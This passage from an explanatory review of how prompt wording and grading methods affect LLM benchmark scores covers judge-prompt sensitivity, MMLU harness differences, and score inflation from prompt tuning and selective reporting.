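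Reasoning helped much less against noisy text. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting on three of the most damaging word-level changes. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without written reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The smaller drop is a statistically significant but tiny improvement. An LLM judge also rated the reasoning slightly lower when the question contained errors, which may be why reasoning didn't help more. Part of the remaining loss could come from the grading instead of the model.

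On some tasks, reasoning can make a model more sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score how well a course of action carries out a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models within a family also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones. The task calls for a judgement of degree and has no set answer to work towards, so extra reasoning may not lead a model to the same score for each paraphrase.

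With images too, larger models were not consistently less sensitive to format. Rosenthal and colleagues compared large and small versions of several models on one dataset. Across the 48 formats, the scores of Qwen2.5-VL spanned 9.1 points for the 7B version and 2.7 for the 32B version. For Gemma-3, the range was 3.9 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger one. GPT-5.2 nano and mini each had a range of 4.2 points, although mini was about ten points more accurate.

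Published tests of sensitivity to wording lag behind the newest models. Even the October version of *Brittlebench* includes nothing newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), one of the few tests with models from late 2026, uses a creative task. It asked ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, to imagine a creature from another planet. Three LLM judges counted how many of ten biological features, such as how the creature moves or reproduces, differed from those of animals on Earth.

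In one study, scores were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so each model's overall score uses six different prompts instead of one. Under the original wording, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 27B and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.56, 4.54 and 4.26, each with a standard error of about 0.3 or 0.4, so even repeating the same prompt could easily have changed their order by chance.

Requesting full biological detail, which asks for more than the original prompt did, raised Grok 4.7's score from 4.6 to 6.8 but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.1 to 3.4. Even capable models can interpret an open-ended request differently, and such a request has no correct answer that would make their responses converge.

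### Making models less sensitive

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews ways to address the problem both when somebody uses the model and when the developer trains it.

Calibration is one way to reduce sensitivity to wording when using a model. You put a meaningless input such as "N/A" into the prompt and see which answer the model is biased toward. That bias can't come from the question, so you correct for it in later answers. You can also search for a wording that copes well with small changes, or ask the question in several ways and combine the answers. All of these methods take extra work for each new task or extra calls to the model, and the sensitivity returns as soon as you stop using them. An evaluator who uses them measures the model together with the remedy, so the score is a misleading measure of typical performance if ordinary users ask once and take the first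 answer.

Developers can instead train a model on several wordings of each task, as BigScience did with T0. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of doing this on four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using PromptSource templates. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 from other kinds of task. Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one.

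Training on varied templates helped the small models most, especially with their worst prompts. For Llama3.2-1B, the score with the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36. One of the simplest schedules, which used a single template in each training batch, worked best for the small models. Two methods that penalize a model for treating equivalent prompts differently were more elaborate but mostly did no better. They helped on the kinds of task the model had trained on, but not on new kinds.

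Mixing templates in a training batch cancels out part of the training, because different wordings of the same example can push a parameter in opposite directions. This happened for 57–64% of the parameters. In his thesis, Sadrieh tried keeping only the updates in the direction that most wordings pushed each parameter. When all of a model's parameters were trained, this nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

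The thesis also helps explain why choosing a better template doesn't solve the problem. On average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the combination of template and example. A template that helped with one question often hurt with another, and very few were the best or worst throughout.

None of the methods that Sadrieh and Štefánik compared came close to removing the effect of wording. After training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance. They started from base models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the gap is probably smaller in the chat models that people use, which have already had far more varied training.

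## How much of the effect comes from the grading and not from the model?

A new prompt can change a benchmark score in two ways. The model may give a different answer, or it may give the same answer in a form that the grading method handles badly. You can't tell from the score alone which happened.

As before, let *s(p)* be the share of questions that the model really gets right with prompt *p*. Let *r(p)* be the share of those right answers that the grader marks right, and *f(p)* the share of wrong answers that it also marks right. The measured score is then

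$$\hat{s}(p) = s(p)\,r(p) + \big(1 - s(p)\big)\,f(p)$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right under each of two prompts, and the grader never marks a wrong answer right. If the grader recognises 98% of the right answers under one prompt and 70% under the other, the scores are 78% and 56%. The model looks very sensitive to wording, although its answers are equally accurate under both prompts.

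### How graders miss right answers

Log-likelihood scoring fails when the harness compares labels that aren't in the prompt. Suppose a template numbers the options in the question about Earth's core from 1 to 4, but the harness still compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The model may put nearly all its probability on "2", for iron, but the harness picks the most probable of the four letters. That letter has little to do with the question, so *r* and *f* are both about 0.25, and the model scores about 25% whether or not it can answer the questions.

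Asking for a set phrase causes a similar problem. If the template requires an answer such as "I have chosen option B", the most probable first word is "I", so the probabilities of the letters at that point are a poor guide to which option the model would go on to name.

Answer extraction can also miss or misread a model's answer. A rule that searches for "Answer:" and a letter finds nothing in "The correct option is B". A looser rule that takes the first capital letter standing alone extracts A from "A close look suggests B". For short open answers, evaluators often use word-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Fifty years" when the answer key has "50 years". Only one of the two words matches, so a correct answer scores 0.5.

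### BLOOM's surplus text

A grader can also penalise a right answer for the text that follows it. BLOOM often kept writing after it had finished a translation, which lowered its scores most on DiaBLa, a set of informal dialogues between English and French speakers. With one solved example in the prompt, BLOOM scored 5.7 BLEU from English to French. When Le Scao and colleagues cut each output at the first new line or at the start of another "= Spanish:" pattern, the score rose to 37.6. From French to English, it rose from 12.1 to 41.4.

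Surplus text matches nothing in the human translation, so it lowers BLEU. The harness allowed up to 512 tokens per answer on DiaBLa, compared with 64 on the WMT'14 news sentences, which left a lot of room for surplus text after a short line of dialogue.

Bawden and Yvon applied the same cut to three other models. These are the scores on DiaBLa from English to French, again with one example:

| Model | Full output | After the cut |
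|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 5.7 | 37.6 |
| mT0, a multilingual relative of T0 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| OPT, a base model trained mostly on English | 15.5 | 20.7 |
| T0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

BLOOM moves from third place to first. In the other direction, with no example in the prompt, OPT's score rises from 0.8 to 36.8, which moves it from joint last to first. The scores of the two models with instruction-style training hardly change, because those models had learned to stop generating text.

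This is unusually clean evidence because only the grading changed. The score of 37.6 measures how well BLOOM translates, but 5.7 isn't an error. It is closer to what a new user would have seen, since anyone using BLOOM without such a filter would have received all the extra text.

The rule also depends on the prompt. It works because BLOOM tends to repeat the prompt's pattern, and Le Scao and colleagues note that the rule is specific to that template. In one of Bawden and Yvon's examples, BLOOM correctly translates two sentences about tigers and then adds facts in French about how fast tigers run. The rule would miss the added text unless it began on a new line.

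### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software used to run MMLU. At least three programs were in use, and all three gave the model five solved examples.

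The prompts were nearly the same. One program left out the line naming the subject and put "Choices:" above the options, and two added "Question:". The scoring rules differed more:

- The original program, from the benchmark's creators, compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM, from Stanford University, took the model's most probable next token and checked whether it was the right letter.
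- The evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter plus the full text of the option.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

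Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B only in the leaderboard's version. LLaMA-65B, the strongest model, lost 15 points there, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which was close to guessing under the other two rules, gained seven. Weak base models often can't connect an option with its letter, as the OLMo results showed, so including the option's text may have helped them. For a strong model, the extra text mainly adds noise, because each option's total depends on its length and phrasing.

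Hugging Face changed the prompt and the scoring rule together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading. But the original program and HELM also used slightly different prompts, and their scores agreed to within 0.1 points on both LLaMA models. The whole-answer rule is therefore a more likely cause than the prompt. EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote the harness to match the original program.

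Comparing only the four letters can also inflate a model's score. Hugging Face describes a case in which the model's most probable next word was "Zygote", which wasn't an option. The original program ignored that word and gave the model a point because the right letter was the most probable of the four, whereas HELM would have given it no point.

### Replacing the rules with a judge

Hua and colleagues tested how much of the published evidence for prompt sensitivity comes from grading errors. They ran seven models: four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks and three with open answers. For each benchmark, GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates by paraphrasing the original prompts.

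The results were graded in two ways. The older method used log-likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions and fixed rules for open answers. In the newer method, the model wrote out an answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the question and the correct answer, decided whether the two answers matched.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point and the average was 90%, about the same as the best template's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring.

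The templates may explain this, since four of the 12 number the options instead of lettering them and another five ask for a set phrase. You would get a standard deviation of roughly 28 points if three or four templates fell to the 25% expected from guessing and the others stayed near 90%. Hua and colleagues don't break the scores down this way, but they report that changing letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of the four open-weight models.

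To measure the stability of rankings, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates and took the average. This table compares the same models under both methods:

| Benchmark | Models | Older scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
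| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions and has no standard extraction rule. Its correlation with the judge was 0.81.

On MATH, the grading rule did as well as the judge. The rule simplifies each expression and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the correct one, so it accepts many forms of the same answer. The problem is therefore crude rules, and an evaluator who can write a good rule doesn't need a judge.

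On ARC-Challenge, almost all the averages and standard deviations stayed the same when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The one clear exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores varied by 2 points when it judged its own answers and by half a point when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Two older models, Llama-2-7B and the first Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern. Llama-2's standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Much of the research from 2023 used models of that generation, so some of the largest gaps it found between prompt layouts may have been scoring errors, especially where the layout changed the option labels.

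### What the judge did not remove

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity may come from grading methods rather than weaknesses in the models. This conclusion is well supported for ARC-Challenge but less so for harder tasks.

For GPQA, the reported correlation with the judge is 0.90 across all seven models, but 0.50 across the four that were also scored the old way. Adding three much stronger models makes any ranking look stable. If those three always ranked above the other four, and the order within each group were random, the average correlation would still be 0.75.

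A correlation of 0.50 among four models is low, since swapping two adjacent models in the ranking still gives 0.80. But a small prompt effect may be enough to produce it. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and small models are likely to have similar scores on it, so a few changed answers could reorder them.

The human check gives more direct evidence. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, making 10,800 judgements in all. They largely agreed with the judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 across all answers. It was lowest, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed least with each other.

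The students' grades also show how often Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. All 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. The choice of template therefore changed whether Gemma 2 was right on nearly half the GPQA questions, with no grading rule involved.

Requiring all 12 templates to agree is a strict test. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of differing from the model's usual result, any two templates would agree on about 90% of questions, but all 12 would agree on only 54%. The GPQA result is therefore compatible with a fairly small effect per template, though it does mean that better grading steadied total scores much more than individual answers.

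The multiple-choice comparison also changes more than the grading. With log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing, and with the judge it writes an answer, possibly with some reasoning first. Part of the improvement could come from letting the model write. NarrativeQA and MATH are better tests of grading alone, because the model writes an answer under both methods. One improved a lot and the other not at all. (Hua and colleagues also give NarrativeQA's starting figure as 0.40 in one place, which would make the improvement larger.)

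This is compatible with the finding that typing errors and stray characters still lower the scores of recent models, because the two studies varied different things. Hua and colleagues changed the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format, but left the question alone. Romanou and colleagues damaged or padded the text itself, which can make a question harder to read however well the answer is graded. Where the studies overlap, they mostly agree. Both found that paraphrases did little harm to most models, though the earlier doubt about paraphrases written by GPT-4o applies to both.

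Some of the loss from padding could still be a grading problem. Romanou and colleagues asked for the letter of the answer, and a model given a prompt full of quotation marks may write its letter in an odd form. Regrading the saved outputs with a judge would settle this.

### Judges have prompts too

Hua and colleagues used essentially one judge prompt, with small changes for each benchmark, so they didn't test whether another wording would have changed the grades. Three studies from 2026 looked at this.

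Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took judge prompts from published work and had a language model write four paraphrases of each. In one version of a prompt, the judge has to answer "Is the response understandable?", and in another it has to decide whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five judge models graded material from 12 datasets at a temperature close to zero.

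When a judge received the identical prompt five times, its verdicts had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa fell to 0.24 by one of the researchers' summaries and 0.40 by another. Ten people who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The judges were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and much less consistent when rating open-ended replies from 1 to 10 (0.28).

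The researchers then had a judge rank four models under each of the five wordings. The order never changed on one set of dialogues, but on SQuAD v2, where the judge compares answers with a correct one, 43% of the models' positions changed from one wording to another, and the average Kendall's tau was 0.18. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and a Qwen model from first to last.

Rankings were least stable on SQuAD, even though its questions have correct answers. This is probably because the four models were about equally good at the task, so small shifts in the judge's ratings were enough to reorder them. Each ranking also used only 100 examples. But many evaluations compare models that are just as close in performance.

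The wording made little difference to how well the judges' scores matched human scores overall. On three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording improved the correlation over the original by at most 0.02. An evaluator who checks a judge only by its correlation with human ratings could easily miss that many of its individual verdicts depend on the wording.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used a stricter control. They sent 880 items to 25 judges under two instructions each, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and sent each instruction twice. For each judge, they then subtracted the agreement between repeats of the same instruction from the agreement between the two different instructions.

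| Judge's task | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Judges from the same company tend to have similar weaknesses, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the first two losses were clearly above that threshold. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", that loss fell to 7.4 points.

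Subtracting the noise has a drawback. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* be the probabilities that a judge gives verdict *k* under the two wordings. The expected change in agreement on an item is

$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. If a judge always answers yes under one wording and no under the other, the loss in agreement is 100 points. If it answers yes 60% of the time under one and 40% under the other, its usual verdict still reverses, but the loss is only 4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew no conclusions where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program, its loss on coherence shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 because its agreement with itself dropped from almost 100% to 68%.

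These results replace a first version that the researchers withdrew. It had only 75 items, always put the right answer first in the pairwise tasks, and included one instruction that reversed the meaning of yes and no. The new version includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. A judge needed 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability.

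On ten of the questions, Yagubyan also tried a second prompt, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. This probably overstates the effect of wording. The second prompt, unlike the first, told the judge to work step by step, and some majorities of 20 votes would change on a rerun with the same prompt. He also chose pairs of answers that were almost equally good, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so many of the choices had no clear winner.

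Deciding whether an answer matches the key is easier than rating quality on a scale or choosing between two good answers, as most of the judges in these studies did. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge agreed closely with students, which suggests that yes-or-no matching is fairly reliable. The SQuAD judge also had a correct answer to compare with, but it gave ratings from 1 to 5, so the wording could more easily change its verdict.

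An evaluator who has saved the models' outputs can check the grading method without running the models again. The evaluator can grade the outputs with two wordings of the judge prompt, repeat the grading with one of them as a control, and read the answers on which the verdicts differ.

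## What goes wrong when a prompt is tuned to the benchmark?

An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on a benchmark and reports the best result can mislead readers in three ways. If the evaluator chose the prompt using the same questions that produced the score, the score is too high, because the winning prompt was partly lucky on those questions. If the evaluator chose it using other labelled questions, the score may be accurate, but a user without labelled questions could not have found that prompt. Finally, a prompt that is best for one dataset can do badly on another dataset of the same task.

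### The best of twenty equal prompts

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% under each of 20 prompts, and the evaluator tests each prompt on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is about 2.05 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 73.8%, which is 3.8 points above the model's true accuracy.

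In practice, the errors are not independent, because every prompt faces the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many easy ones, all 20 scores go up together. This shared luck makes the scores less precise, but it favours no prompt, so it doesn't inflate the winner's score on average. Only the rest of the error does. If *r* is the correlation between two prompts' errors, a share *r* of the variance is common to all the prompts and a share 1 − *r* is specific to each. With *K* equally good prompts, *n* questions and accuracy *p*, the expected inflation is

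$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-r}$$

where κ<sub>K</sub> is the average maximum of *K* independent draws from a standard normal distribution (1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100). At a correlation of 0.8, the inflation in the example falls from 3.8 points to 1.7.

An evaluator can estimate the correlation *r* from saved results. If two prompts have the same accuracy *p*, and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the questions, then *r* = 1 − *d*/(2*p*(1 − *p*)). At 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means exactly one prompt is right on 8.4% of the questions.

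| Prompts tried | 500 questions, *r* = 0 | 500 questions, *r* = 0.8 | 50 questions, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |

Trying 100 prompts instead of 5 roughly doubles the inflation, while using 50 questions instead of 500 roughly triples it.

Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and *e* that of the errors specific to each prompt. The winner's average lead over the mean prompt then splits into two parts:

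$$\underbrace{\kappa_K \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}}_{\text{real}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\kappa_K \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

Suppose *s* is 2 points and the correlation is again 0.8. On 500 questions, the top-scoring of 20 prompts is really 3.4 points better than the average one, and its score is 0.7 points too high. On 50 questions, the top-scoring prompt is only 2.1 points better, and its score is 4.5 points too high. An evaluator who searches on too few questions therefore finds a worse prompt and overrates it more.

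### How large is the inflation in practice?

Hu and Tang measured how much tuning a prompt inflates its score by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection questions. They then tested the final instruction on 600 other questions. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the other 600, depending on the task and model. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

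Sometimes the whole improvement in the selection score was luck. When tuning for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that was already good, selection scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. Hu and Tang saw the same problem with GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a language model read the mistakes they lead to. When the task was to sort bank customers' questions by topic, the score on 16 selection questions rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

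In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They compared the winning prompt's score on the questions used to select it with a reference score. The score on the selection questions was higher by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method.

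Some of that difference is not inflation. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are almost equal when scores differ by only a few points, so it falls below the best prompt's true score whenever that prompt really is better than the rest. Another of their methods allows a fairer comparison by picking the winner on half of the questions, scoring it on the other half, and averaging the results over ten random splits. The winner's score on the questions used to select it was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average, and that gap is probably closer to the true inflation. On the mathematics questions, an error of this size could still determine whether tuning seemed to have helped, because several models' reference scores with tuned and default prompts differed by less than a point.

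Noisy grading makes the problem worse. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to tune a research agent built on GPT-5.4. LLM judges helped score the agent's reports from 0 to 1, mainly on citation quality. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks about other topics, a gain about 39% as large.

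Almost half of the words in the winning prompt were answers to the training questions, but Lumer and colleagues found that these memorised answers did not raise the agent's score, even on the questions they came from. They instead attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. This explanation is plausible given the size of the gap and the number of candidates. The confidence interval for the test gain implies that a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The gap of 0.123 is just under two standard errors, and the program had picked the best of six rewrites.

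The loss is often smaller. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 optimised prompts gained 7.9 points on average on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 on test questions. Of the 12 prompts that improved during tuning, three did worse than the original on the test, each by one question.

### Labels that a zero-shot user doesn't have

Choosing the prompt on separate questions removes the inflation, but those questions need labels too. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) asked how well one can choose a prompt using only the few solved examples in a few-shot prompt. At the time, researchers often called a result few-shot because the prompt had about five examples, even though they had used many more to choose its wording. Perez and colleagues called this "tuned" few-shot learning, as opposed to "true" few-shot learning, where the examples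 in the prompt are the only labelled data available.

The researchers tested nine base models, from a small relative of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on questions about facts such as where Dante was born. Each of the 41 kinds of fact had about 12 candidate prompts and five solved examples. To rate a prompt, they hid the answer to one example, put the other four examples into the prompt and recorded the probability the model gave the hidden answer. They repeated this for every example and chose the prompt with the best average. They also tried a related method that adds the examples one at a time.

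Both methods were only slightly better than picking a prompt at random. They closed 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and their choices scored 5 to 7 points below the best. For most models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. For the largest GPT-3, the chosen prompt was the best one in 21% of cases, compared with 9% by chance. Using up to 40 examples didn't consistently help with the models the researchers tried it on.

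Perez and colleagues seem to have identified the best prompt by its score on the test questions, about 120 for each kind of fact, and then reported that same score. If so, part of the 5 to 7 points is selection inflation. But this would not explain why the chosen prompts did so little better than average ones.

Unlike in 2021, evaluators now mostly give instruction-tuned models a plain request. Paraphrasing the question changes the score very little for most recent models, so choosing among wordings often helps less. People can also do more with a few dozen labels. Perez and colleagues could only choose from a fixed list, whereas a current optimiser uses the failures to write new prompts. Lumer and colleagues used 48 labelled tasks, 24 to learn from and 24 to choose between prompts, and got a real gain on the test set.

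The labels still count as data, though. Perez and colleagues argue that a method that chooses its prompt using labelled examples should be compared with other methods, including ordinary training, that get the same number of examples. They cite OpenAI's CLIP model, which had a high "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. CLIP's developers had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and they reported that tuning the prompts alone had added 5% to the accuracy. Someone with a new kind of photograph and no labels couldn't have tuned the prompts this way.

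### Favourable prompts on a leaderboard

Readers of a leaderboard usually see one score per model and task, and can't tell how many prompts the developer tried. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) looked at how much difference trying more prompts could make to the scores of embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which a search engine, for example, can use to find texts with similar meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction that describes the task. MTEB, the main family of benchmarks for embedding models, runs each model with a single instruction per task, and developers may supply their own instructions.

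Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on 11 tasks. Three language models wrote about 40 short instructions for each task, such as a request to classify a review. For most of the embedding models, the scores reported on MTEB tended to be above the median across these prompts. But on several tasks, the three BGE models had reported scores near the bottom of the range or below it. Their default instruction is about searching for relevant passages, and it is the same for every task, even judging the sentiment of tweets.

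Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then calculated how the ranking would change if a developer chose the best prompts. When BGE-large used its best prompt on each task and the other models kept their default prompts, it rose from fifth place to third. This result is fragile. When they resampled the tasks and prompts 1,000 times, BGE-large's average rank improved only from 4.1 with the reported prompts to 3.9 with its best ones, and the model it had overtaken stayed ahead on average. The top two models kept their places even when the others used their best prompts.

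The changes were much larger when one party set all the prompts. By giving one model its best prompts and all the others their worst, the researchers could put any of the six in first place, including BGE-small, which had been last. This can't happen on a public leaderboard where developers set only their own prompts. But a company that publishes a comparison of its new model with competitors' models controls every prompt, and readers would have trouble noticing if it had chosen them this way.

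Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare selectively reporting prompts to p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in several defensible ways and publishes the analysis that gives a statistically significant result. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Each analysis may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the published one will take it too seriously. Similarly, each of a developer's prompts may be reasonable and allowed by the benchmark's rules.

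Neither practice requires an intention to deceive. A developer will naturally try some prompts while building a model and use the one that works for the final evaluation, without thinking of this as a search. But a p-hacked effect often doesn't exist, whereas anyone can rerun a favourable prompt on the same questions and get much the same score. The score misleads only if readers assume an ordinary prompt would give the same score, or compare it with that of a model whose developer tried just one prompt.

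The study is better evidence that such selection could raise scores than that developers did it. Three of the six models had nearly identical default instructions, and the BGE models used one instruction throughout. Neither pattern suggests that somebody picked the best prompt for each model and task. The reported scores may have been above the median because the models saw similar instructions in training, or because the default instructions were well written. All six models were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

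### Does the best prompt stay the best?

If prompts are close in quality, a new sample of questions will often produce a new winner. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts for MMLU and 20 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They ran three models with at most about 7 billion parameters on five random samples of 50, 100 and 200 questions. For each pair of samples, they compared the two rankings of the prompts. These are the results with 200 questions:

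| Model | Dataset | Average rank correlation | Pairs of samples with the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 10% |

Choosing at random among 20 prompts would give the same winner 5% of the time. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, each of the five samples had a different winner. The correlations can still be high because the bad prompts stay at the bottom while the good ones change places. Du and colleagues write that rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their results show the opposite for Mistral and Phi.

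Accuracies on GSM8K were only about 23–37%, which is low for these models. Some prompts may have led to answers that the grader couldn't parse. If so, the GSM8K ranking would partly reflect answer format rather than the quality of the instructions.

Someone who just wants a good prompt doesn't need to worry much about this instability, since a prompt that loses first place to a near-equal is still almost as accurate. It matters more for claims that one wording is the best. If two prompts give different results on 8.4% of questions, as in the earlier example, and their true accuracies are one percentage point apart, the evaluator would need about 3,400 questions for that difference to be twice its standard error.

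Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for variation between samples. This helped in some settings, most clearly for Qwen on small samples of GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. In others it made no difference or did slightly worse. With only five samples, the estimates of variation are also very rough.

### Moving to another dataset

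A prompt can pass a test on fresh questions and still fit the dataset better than the task. In an early study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, used an automatic optimiser to tune prompts for GPT-3.5 on 16 datasets from six kinds of task. They then tested each prompt on the other datasets of its kind. The table compares some of these prompts with ones tuned on the test dataset itself:

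| Task | Tuned on | Tested on | Score | Score of a prompt tuned there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | Flipkart | Yelp | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| Everyday knowledge | PIQA | OpenbookQA | 69.2 | 80.1 |
| Everyday knowledge | OpenbookQA | SocialIQA | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | RTE | HANS | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| Questions about a passage | Numerical answers | Answers in words | 20.1 | 63.1 |

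The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which uses F1. In that row, the optimiser was given only questions with numerical answers, so it presumably wrote prompts that asked for a number. Prompts tuned on questions answered in words did well on both kinds of question.

The other gaps are harder to predict. Prompts tuned on RTE lost hardly anything on HANS, even though HANS was built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. Prompts tuned on one shop's reviews, however, could lose ten points on another site's. The scores of the five prompts tuned on Flipkart had a standard deviation of 8.7 points on Yelp, so some of them probably transferred well. On SocialIQA, prompts tuned on OpenbookQA beat those tuned on SocialIQA itself. Li and colleagues think this is partly because OpenbookQA's questions are more varied, which may lead to more general instructions.

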